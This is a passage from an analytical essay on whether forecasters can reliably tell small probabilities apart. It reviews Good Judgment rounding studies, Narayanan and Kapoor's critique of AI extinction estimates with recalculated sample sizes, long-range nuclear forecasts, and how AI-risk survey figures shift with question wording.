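Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many bins a set of forecasts needs. They rounded the forecasts into progressively more bins and looked for the smallest number at which the median rounding error was no longer significantly above zero. Across the 375 questions with enough data, the average was 6.1 bins, with a standard deviation of 4.4. On 42% of the questions it was more than seven, so the official scale of probability words was too coarse for them. They also sorted the questions into eleven regions and fifteen topics, and found that neither predicted the number of bins well.

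They then made the same calculation for each person. The average superforecaster could reliably use 11.3 bins. Other people could use far fewer. The regression implies about three for an otherwise average man who worked alone, had no training and never became a superforecaster. The 6.1 is probably higher than three because it pools many people's answers to one question, and more answers make smaller losses detectable.

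Skill was the strongest predictor after superforecaster status. A one-standard-deviation improvement in median Brier score was associated with about 1.6 more bins. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of questions answered was associated with 1.1 more, the hour of training with 0.7 more, and working in a team with 0.4 more. The researchers acknowledge that the figure for questions answered is hard to interpret, because a longer record also makes small losses easier to detect. The figures for training and teamwork are more reliable because the project assigned both at random.

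Education, numeracy, abstract reasoning and thinking style did almost nothing to predict who made finer distinctions. The researchers take this as good news for organisations, because an hour's training is much cheaper than hiring mathematicians. But they had already adjusted for each person's Brier score, so the regression shows only that, among equally accurate people, the numerate ones didn't make finer distinctions. Numeracy could still matter by making people more accurate, since Mellers and colleagues report that the more accurate forecasters did better on tests of intelligence and numeracy.

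The bin counts also provide little evidence about whether forecasters can distinguish small probabilities. Eleven equal bins are each about nine percentage points wide, so risks of 1% and 5% both fall in the lowest one.

### Rounding to the nearest 5% or 10%

In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner write that superforecasters lost accuracy even when Barbara Mellers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 5%, while regular forecasters lost little from rounding to the nearest 20%. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), a journal paper by Mellers and others, gives a different account. The researchers rounded to the nearest 5%, 10% and 33%, and superforecasters' scores became significantly worse at 10%. Rounding to the nearest 10% made no difference for the two comparison groups, whose accuracy declined only at 33%. The 2019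 chapter, which Tetlock co-wrote, likewise mentions only the superforecasters' losses at 10% and 33%.

Both accounts could be true if the book counts any loss of accuracy and the paper counts only statistically significant losses. Rounding a calibrated forecaster's estimates to the nearest 10% adds about 0.0008 to her Brier score, and rounding to the nearest 5% adds about 0.0002. The superforecasters' average score was 0.093, so rounding to the nearest 5% would worsen it by roughly 0.2%, which a significance test could easily miss. Until someone publishes the underlying numbers, the paper's version is safer to quote.

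Neither version shows that small probabilities are safe to round. Rounding to the nearest 10% turns 1% into 0%, while Friedman and colleagues' seven bins turn it into 7%. For a calibrated forecaster, rounding 1% to 0% adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, so this test could hardly have detected the change. Under the log score, a 0% forecast would receive an infinite penalty the first time such an event happened.

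Tetlock and Gardner also report that forecasters who stick to multiples of ten are less accurate on average than those who also use fives, who are less accurate than those who use single percentage points. In the data that Friedman and colleagues analysed, 49% of forecasts were multiples of 10%, another 25% were multiples of 5%, and about a quarter were finer than that. The average forecaster used 22 different values in the tournament's second year and 30 in each of the next two.

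The extra digits did not necessarily make anyone more accurate. Friedman and colleagues expected rounding to hurt people who avoided multiples of ten more than others, but it did not after they allowed for skill and the other factors. A commenter on Econlib's review suggested another explanation: someone who averages several people's estimates will often get a figure like 23%, and averages tend to be more accurate than single guesses. The project's own training told forecasters to average the estimates they found. Extra digits are also easy to fake, and another commenter predicted that everyone who makes up forecasts would start quoting three decimal places once the finding was widely known.

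### Lewis's case against rounding

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis argues that failing to detect a loss of accuracy when ordinary forecasters round does not show that the loss is zero, so readers should not conclude from this research that everyone except superforecasters may as well round. The losses grow steadily with coarser rounding and with greater skill, as one would expect if ordinary forecasters also lose a little accuracy each time they round, but too little to detect.

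Friedman and colleagues' results mostly support him. They used more questions than the 2015 paper and found that rounding forecasts to seven bins reduced accuracy by a mean of 0.5% among untrained people working alone. That loss was highly statistically significant, but the median loss of 0.2% was not.

Lewis also doubts that people have a fixed number of bins in their heads. If they did, and variation within each bin were random, rounding would remove only noise. He thinks it more plausible that each estimate has some error, which shrinks as people get better. Someone who can't decide between 10% and 15% but leans towards 10% may sensibly say 12%, and rounding removes the lean. A commenter on niplav's post made a related point about an imaginary forecaster, Omar, whose events happen equally often whether he gives them 5% or 15%. If the events he gives 25% happen more often than those he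 gives 5%, they must also happen more often than those he gives 15%, so he can't be random within every ten-point stretch and still have skill over the whole scale.

But Lewis goes further and says that rounding "definitely shouldn't" improve accuracy, which the results in the lowest bin contradict. There, rounding produced statistically significant improvements in ordinary forecasters' median scores under both scoring rules. His argument works for a calibrated forecaster, whose unrounded figure already makes the best use of what she knows. An overconfident forecaster's 1% reflects some knowledge but tends to be too low, so rounding it to 7% can remove more error than knowledge.

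Lewis could answer that rounding is a poor way to correct overconfidence. He expects perfect calibration would shift a good forecaster's figures without changing their order, so events she puts at 1% would still happen less often than events she puts at 5%. If the same is true of ordinary forecasters, a smooth correction that turned 1% into 4% and 10% into 11%, for instance, would be more accurate than turning both into 7%. The Good Judgment Project applied a smooth correction to whole crowds, but in the opposite direction. Its best formula averaged people's forecasts on the log-odds scale and then pushed the average towards 0% or 100%, because a crowd's average tends to be less extreme than its members' combined knowledge justifies. Mellers and colleagues report that this beat a simple average by as much as 60%.

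Friedman and colleagues did not compare rounding with a smooth correction of individual forecasts, so their result shows only that ordinary people's low figures were too extreme as they stood. It leaves open whether those figures contain usable information. Fitting a correction requires a record of past forecasts and outcomes, which most people who give a P(doom) don't have.

### Limits of the evidence

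The rounding was simulated. The project never asked anyone to answer in words or on a seven-point scale, so the study can't show whether being asked for a number makes people think more carefully or become overconfident. Friedman and colleagues respond that an analyst who writes "very unlikely" must already have decided roughly where the event falls on the scale, and that nobody can score a word without first turning it into a number. This is a fair defence of the method, but it leaves open how asking for a number affects judgement.

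The short time horizon is a bigger problem for applying the results to AI. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed, and the study has no forecasts that look several years ahead. Sandy Sillman, a superforecaster and retired atmospheric scientist, explained in a comment on Econlib's review that the tournament couldn't test predictions about climate change because a meaningful question would have needed at least ten years. The organisers asked two climate-related questions, both about the next few months. He thought most superforecasters would have set aside the long-term trend and looked for specialists' short-range forecasts. Whether this skill extends to unprecedented events is a separate question.

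The forecasters were also volunteers who made at least 25 forecasts in a year. About 83% were men, 74% were US citizens and 57% had postgraduate training. Friedman and colleagues argue that professional analysts, who train for longer and revise their views more often, should be able to make even finer distinctions. That is plausible, given how much an hour's training helped, but they did not test any professionals. All the main studies of rounding in these tournaments come from members of the Good Judgment team, so an independent test on other data would be very useful.

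Nobody appears to have repeated the full test in 2025 or 2026, with either human forecasters or AI systems. The closest thing to a replication is an older, informal test described by niplav, in which a user called tenthkrige rounded Metaculus forecasts on the odds scale. Metaculus's own predictions seemed to lose accuracy at finer levels of rounding than the community's did. That would fit the tournament pattern if Metaculus's predictions were the better forecasts, but niplav warns that the values are hard to read off the chart.

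Two recent papers on language models touch on rounding but do not test its effect on accuracy. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tried many instructions to forecasting models, including one not to favour round numbers unnecessarily, but it did not round the models' answers and rescore them. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) had models translate percentages into words and back, and notes that a model may fail to recover the original figure simply because it uses only a few distinct values. Such a model's forecasts would be coarse from the start, but the experiment did not check any forecasts against real events.

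A proper test of how rounding affects language models' accuracy should be feasible, because it would only require rescoring their existing answers. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, which includes a model run in October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of the best models by 0.017 Brier points. Rounding to seven equal bins would worsen a calibrated forecaster's score by about 0.0017, a tenth of that gap, so the test would need a large set of questions.

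## Whether a track record can show skill with small probabilities

A good record of forecasting elections and border clashes does not prove that someone can judge a one-in-a-hundred risk. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the organisers of the intelligence tournaments chose questions that experts had placed between 10% and 90%, so that skill would make a difference. When a superforecaster said 1%, an open question had probably become nearly settled, perhaps because the deadline was a week away and nothing had happened. The superforecasters' strong results in the lowest probability bin may therefore come more from following the news closely than from skill at judging rare events. The three researchers expect the benefits of selecting and training forecasters to fall towards zero as events get rarer, though they add that nobody knows where the benefits end.

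Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), where they argue that no track record could justify an estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

### Past cases, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that a probability estimate is not credible on its own. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a forecast owes them a justification, and Narayanan and Kapoor see only three possible sources for one.

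One basis for a probability estimate is past cases. A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who make up the reference class. Choosing the class always involves some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice matters more in politics. Before 2015 no country had left the eurozone, and Tetlock has noted that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI extinction, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps us judge whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and those are the main unknowns.

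A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause one. No one has a comparable model of technological progress and government.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which we might trust if her past judgements were good. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such skill carries over. If a brilliant election forecaster announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, her election record would not make the landing more believable. Long-range forecasts also take too long to check. Researchers have tried to get round the delay with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. In some tests it has worked as well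 as ordinary scoring, but if none of the forecasters has any evidence, it can't provide it.

Their last objection is the mathematical one that scoring can't expose someone who greatly overstates rare risks. They suspect that many forecasters do overstate AI risk, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety work or forecasting. If election forecasters favoured incumbents, a few elections would reveal the bias, but nothing similar would correct a bias about extinction.

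### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

To support this claim, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who assess different sets of events. In both sets, the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% even to a one-in-a-million event. They estimate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better average score with the log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

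The derivation compares F's advantage with the effect of luck. G's floor is ε, here 0.01. F and G give different forecasts only for events whose true probability is below ε, and these make up a fraction ε of all events. On those events F's expected advantage is roughly ε with the log score and ε² with the Brier score, ignoring constant factors. Averaged over all events, it shrinks to ε² and ε³. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so luck moves each forecaster's average score by about √(0.1/N) after N forecasts. F's advantage stands out only when it is much larger than this, so N has to grow as 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. With ε at 0.01, that means 10⁸ and 10¹² forecasts.

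This argument is right to within an order of magnitude, and if anything it makes the log score look better than it is. But the numbers are so large mainly because F and G forecast different events. F might get a run of surprising elections while G gets predictable ones, and it takes an enormous number of forecasts for this luck to even out. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels. For example, if F and G both give a candidate 63%, they get the same score whoever wins.

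The last three rows of this table show the number of independent forecasts F needs for a 95% chance of outscoring G. These rows are a new calculation, because Narayanan and Kapoor did not publish a same-events version.

| Setup | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, as published | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different events, with constant factors included | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
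| Same events, true probabilities from 0% to 100% | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same events, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

Under the log score, the average difference between F's and G's scores on a shared event is about ε²/4, and the variance of that difference is also about ε²/4. A 95% chance of winning requires an expected lead of 1.645 standard deviations, which takes about 10.8/ε² forecasts. The number of forecasts needed therefore grows with the square of 1/ε, not the fourth power. If the organisers ask only about rare events, they avoid the 99 questions in every 100 on which F and G agree, and the number needed falls to about 10.8/ε.

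A thousand rare events is still a lot, given that the intelligence tournaments had a few hundred questions in total. A conventional significance test would need about four times as many events again to detect the gap 95% of the time. But the result is far from Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that a forecaster's habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

Their example is also a hard case, because G's error is usually mild. Half of the events below 1% have true probabilities above 0.5%, so G overstates those by less than a factor of two. Their main worry is a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million, and her error is much easier to detect. If she gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, that record is about 20 times likelier if the true chances were negligible than if she was right. In general, it takes about 3/p such non-events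 to reach the same 20-to-1 ratio against a stated probability p, or roughly 30 for someone who says 10%.

Suppose that fifty comparable events have happened and none became a disaster. That would happen 61% of the time if each event had a 1% chance of disaster (0.99⁵⁰), but only 0.5% of the time if each had a 10% chance (0.9⁵⁰). The record is about 117 times as likely under the 1% figure, which is enough to leave someone who began 100 to 1 in favour of 10% roughly undecided. The same record hardly separates 1% from 0.1%, because it is only 1.6 times as likely under the lower figure.

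### Rare events in practice

Seismologists have the comparable events that AI forecasters lack, and even they find small differences hard to detect. Serafini and colleagues compared two hypothetical forecasts for the same 10,000 map cells, one giving each cell a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and the other a third of that. The first implies about ten earthquakes and the second about three. If 0.1% were correct, the log score would clearly favour it only 30% of the time and the Brier score 21%. Usually the result would be inconclusive, though it would almost never favour the wrong forecast. A tenfold gap would be far easier to detect, because 10,000 cells at 0.01% would produce only about one earthquake.

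*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) reports that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution of outcomes from a forecast that gets the extremes wrong. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of scores that average over everything. The paper recommends checking reliability on extreme outcomes separately, for the same reason one would ask F and G only about rare events.

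By comparison, ordinary forecasting skill takes far fewer questions to detect. Telling the Future's *The forecasting proficiency test*, by a Good Judgment participant, suggests around 100 questions to separate accurate forecasters from lucky ones, but that may be too few. The simulation in *comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* compared a perfect forecaster with noisier ones on the same questions. With 100 questions and a fairly large gap in skill, a significance test detected the difference less than half the time.

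G's habit of never going very low is probably common. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a friend, Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and has to estimate the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure there won't be one, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed overstates the risk about 700-fold. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large studies of expert prediction, admits in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

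### What counts as comparable to an AI catastrophe

A track record can therefore show whether a forecaster can make coarse distinctions between small probabilities, such as 10% and 1%, if there are enough comparable events. For AI, the disagreement is mostly about which events count as comparable.

The obvious candidates are AI systems that already exist. Companies have released far more than fifty models without causing a catastrophe, and that record could go into the calculation above. But it is hardly evidence against most people who give a high P(doom), because they are worried about systems much more capable than today's and would also have predicted no catastrophe so far. It does count against anyone who thought that each new model carried a 10% chance of disaster.

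Someone could instead count major inventions, none of which has wiped out humanity. This gives a low estimate, which will persuade readers who think AI is like earlier inventions such as the steam engine. Readers who think AI is different because it might pursue its own goals will reject the comparison, and more data on past inventions will not settle the disagreement.

Even plentiful data on the right kind of event may not support an estimate for a much larger one. The death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks follow a clear statistical pattern, and titotal extends it to an attack that kills everyone, which gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction within 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, because the data cover about three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the trend curved down very slightly, the figure would be a thousand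 times lower or more. AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, so a similar exercise for AI would start from less data, all of it about present technology.

### Replies from forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor's critics mostly attack their claim that without past cases or a theory, a probability is only a feeling "dressed up" as a number. The blogger Scott Alexander had already defended probabilities for one-off events in the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much the speaker knows. Someone should give heads a 50% chance both for a fair coin and for a coin they know is biased in an unknown direction. Likewise, "no" is the right answer both to whether vaccines cause autism, which scientists have studied thoroughly, and to whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody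 has ever suggested. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the answer can ask.

Alexander also points to Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters. If they give a president a 17% chance of impeachment, the figure is not based on an urn or a physical model, but their forecasts are well calibrated, and a trader would do better using their number than a different one. He sees no reason to deny that such a number is a probability, but if someone insists, he is happy to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way.

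Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this. They say they have no objection in principle to probabilities for unique events. Their complaint is about the evidence for AI forecasts in particular and the use of those forecasts to make policy. Samotsvety's calibration doesn't address that complaint, because it was measured on questions that resolve. Alexander agrees that people should hold AI probabilities more loosely than others, but he thinks a number is still the clearest way to express a loosely held view.

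He adds that someone who truly knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that most people start much lower because they know that technologies rarely destroy the world. The second claim is more convincing than the first. A person who knew nothing about AI, pandemics or asteroids could not give each a 50% chance of being the thing that ends humanity, because the total would exceed 100%. An estimate always depends on some view about which possibilities belong together, which is the reference-class problem again.

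Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to the essay by pointing out that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts themselves. They say, for example, that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and she asks by how much. She also argues that a forecast can be useful without a clear reference class. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had no obvious one, yet the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while commentators were still contradicting one another. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good answer to the demand for past cases, but it doesn't address the objection about rare events, since 34% and 70% are not small probabilities.

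Her more promising suggestion is to ask about events on the way to a catastrophe. She imagines one person who puts AI extinction at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. They agree that they would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person thinks such an attack has a 1% chance and would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second thinks it has an 80% chance and would barely change their estimate. Whether the attack happens will provide evidence about the forecasts of 1% and 80%, even if the extinction figures are never tested.

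Such questions can also expose an inconsistency before any outcome is known. If the attack has a 1% chance, and extinction would have a one-in-a-thousand chance after it, then extinction has at least a one-in-100,000 chance overall, so the first person can't consistently say one in a million.

Hickman also suggests keeping track of who is repeatedly wrong about AI in the short run. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts in 2022, offers a first test. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the organisers' report from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers the 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and people's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so the record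 so far favours neither the worried nor the unworried.

The track record on AI alone favours the experts, who were also the more worried group. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The experts also gave higher probabilities to AI's results on three other benchmarks. Multiplying the four ratios of expert to superforecaster probabilities gives a combined ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. That overstates their advantage, because all four results followed from AI improving faster than people expected, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. A person can also be right about the pace of progress and wrong about whether it leads to extinction.

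### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

Almost all of this evidence covers a few years at most, whereas P(doom) figures often cover decades. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, reviewed past long-range forecasting exercises and found little to learn from them. Many of the forecasts were too vague to check, and few came with probabilities.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) had better data. Their paper, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers chose these topics because they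 change slowly, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of predicting them. The last deadlines passed in 2022.

The table shows the average Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts. The base-rate method uses the actual frequency of change as its forecast for every question, though nobody could have known that frequency beforehand.

| Forecast | Nuclear status | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| No change anywhere | 0.12 | 0.23 |
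| Actual base rate for every question | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |

People beat both simple methods on both topics. Specialists in nuclear proliferation also did clearly better than the other forecasters. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage over non-specialists.

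These results disprove the claim that nobody can forecast politics decades ahead, but the evidence is thin. Only three countries changed their nuclear status, and the researchers counted two of them in both the 1988 and the 1997 data. Tetlock and colleagues describe the questions as easy and the period as calm. The forecasters spent roughly a minute on each country, so they might have forecast better with more time.

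The study can't show whether anyone can tell small probabilities apart over the long run. Forecasters had to answer in steps of 10%, and when some complained, the researchers told them to give 0% to anything closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero, and a 4% risk looks the same in the data as a one-in-a-million risk.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in combat, which is closer to the problem of P(doom). Proliferation specialists put the chance over the next 25 years at 11% on average, and everyone else put it at 18%. No one used a nuclear weapon, so the specialists scored better. But that outcome is only about 1.09 times as likely if the chance was 11% as if it was 18%. If someone had used one in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, since they had put the chance for that period at 5% and the others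 at 13%. The two groups' estimates for the full century, which ends in 2097, were close, at 40% and 42%.

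## How far AI-risk figures move with wording, respondents and events

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, but researchers can check whether people give roughly the same figure when the question changes a little. Large differences would discredit the figures, though steady figures could still be wrong.

### Percentages, odds and examples

The largest known swing comes from a survey of 912 college graduates that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. Respondents estimated the percentage chance of various disasters by 2100. Their median was 5% for human extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

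The researchers then asked the same group again, using a different form. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris of 80,000 Hours that it began with ten examples of unlikely events and their true probabilities. These included getting tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then estimated the chance of each disaster by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, both more than half a million times lower than before.

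The new form changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the result. People mostly see percentages used for fairly likely events, such as rain or election results, and odds used for remote ones, such as lottery wins. The same probability can therefore feel tiny as 1% and large as 1 in 100. But the percentage format can't explain the whole result, because the same graduates could use very small percentages. Their median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.001%.

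The examples seem to have mattered a lot. When the researchers repeated the survey without the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest one that remained. Karger thinks these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may just mean that the risk is very low. If they only meant that, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is really an estimate.

Examples can also improve an answer. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that someone in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, which is closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Karger doesn't yet know whether examples help on average, or whether they would help with a risk that has no past cases.

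Asking people about a remote risk changes how they see it. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but overweight them when asked to think about them.

Other public surveys widen the range of estimates. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, reports that its earlier survey of Americans found a median of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. Some surveys have not let respondents give very low answers. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes one from 2015 whose lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", so anyone who thought the risk was one in a million had to choose 1%.

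### Four questions for AI researchers

AI researchers' answers look much steadier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in autumn 2023.

Nearly all respondents answered a question about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They assumed such machines would exist one day and divided 100% among possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts also asked each person one of three questions, picked at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

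| Event | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The answers to the question about control don't fit with the others. Losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than the broader event. But the median estimate for losing control was twice as high, and the mean was about three percentage points higher. A difference in means that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, and the medians differed in the same way in the 2022 survey. Mentioning a specific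 mechanism may have made the danger easier to imagine.

The jump in the median from 5% to 10% makes the difference in answers look larger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median often falls on one of those two figures rather than between them. The share of researchers who gave at least 10% ranged from 41% to 51% across the three extinction questions, and exceeded half only on the question about control.

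A median can also stay the same while the distribution of answers changes. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, but the median was 5% both times.

The repeated 5% might therefore be a stock answer for "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues against this. She says someone whose real guess was 0.0001% would probably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers gave much higher figures, such as 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those were also confused attempts to write a tiny number. She adds that the huge drop in the public survey has been found only once, as far as she knows.

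Her argument about high answers is good, but people use surprisingly large numbers to express optimism. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

Grace also found a median of 5% among researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. She uses this to show that the result didn't come from people already worried about AI being more likely to respond. But since these researchers gave the same figure as everyone else, the figure may not reflect much thought.

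Wording changes these researchers' answers on other subjects. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, and the same chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, though the two achievements are nearly the same. The extinction figures varied far less, but all four questions asked for percentages, and none came with a list of rare events. We don't know what AI researchers would say if asked to answer in the form "1 in X".

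### Objections to the AI Impacts survey

Several researchers dispute the survey's approach in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that some told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which not every researcher accepts. The general question about long-run outcomes made this assumption, but the three extinction questions did not and produced higher means, so the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the results.

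Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Specifying a mechanism might not have lowered the figures, since the question that did so, about losing control, got the highest ones. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents did any careful risk analysis, and that objection is harder to answer. Grace treats the figures as rough estimates that should prompt more investigation, and says that experts' answers are often inconsistent.

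Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part. Grace kept any mention of risk out of the invitation, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. These checks are reassuring about people who opened the survey, but less informative about those who ignored the invitation. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored it because she doesn't generally respond to strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract more junior people.

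Familiarity with the subject may also matter. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Grace found that people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. Neither result shows whether learning about the risk makes people worry or worried people choose to learn about it.

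AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but the FAQ lists those results as "coming soon". The newest answers it reports are from 2023, when AI systems were much less capable.

### Superforecasters and experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was more demanding. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, wrote explanations and argued with one another, with prizes for persuading people. Some summaries swap the two group sizes, but the counts by field add up to 80 experts, with 32 specialists in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate.

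The table gives the median probability of AI causing human extinction by each date. The public figures come from the graduates' answers in percentages.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Public | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |

AI experts put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2030 about 200 times as high as superforecasters did, but only eight times as high by 2100. The gap also depends on the outcome. The experts' median probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6%, six times the superforecasters' 1%. For a catastrophe by 2100 that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the experts' median was 20%, about twice the superforecasters' 9%.

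The medians hide much larger disagreements within each group. The highest superforecaster estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding answers of exactly 0%. Most AI experts' estimates fell between one in a thousand and near certainty, and a couple were much lower. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* found forecasts of exactly zero for every type of extinction risk it examined, most of them from superforecasters. The author assumes these forecasters meant an astronomically small risk, but their answers don't show how small.

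A commenter on Morris's post suspected that some forecasters were answering a different question. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than about 5,000 survivors, which would require the deaths of 99.99994% of the population. Someone picturing the deaths of 99%, which would leave 80 million survivors, could easily give too high a figure.

Karger reports that before any discussion, the median probability given for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. After months of argument, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap had roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger doesn't put much weight on even this change. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed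 the other's views.

Some of the debates made no progress. Karger describes exchanges in which an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate and a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. Everyone had also received a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. The experts may have given figures near 5% partly because they had just seen that number several times.

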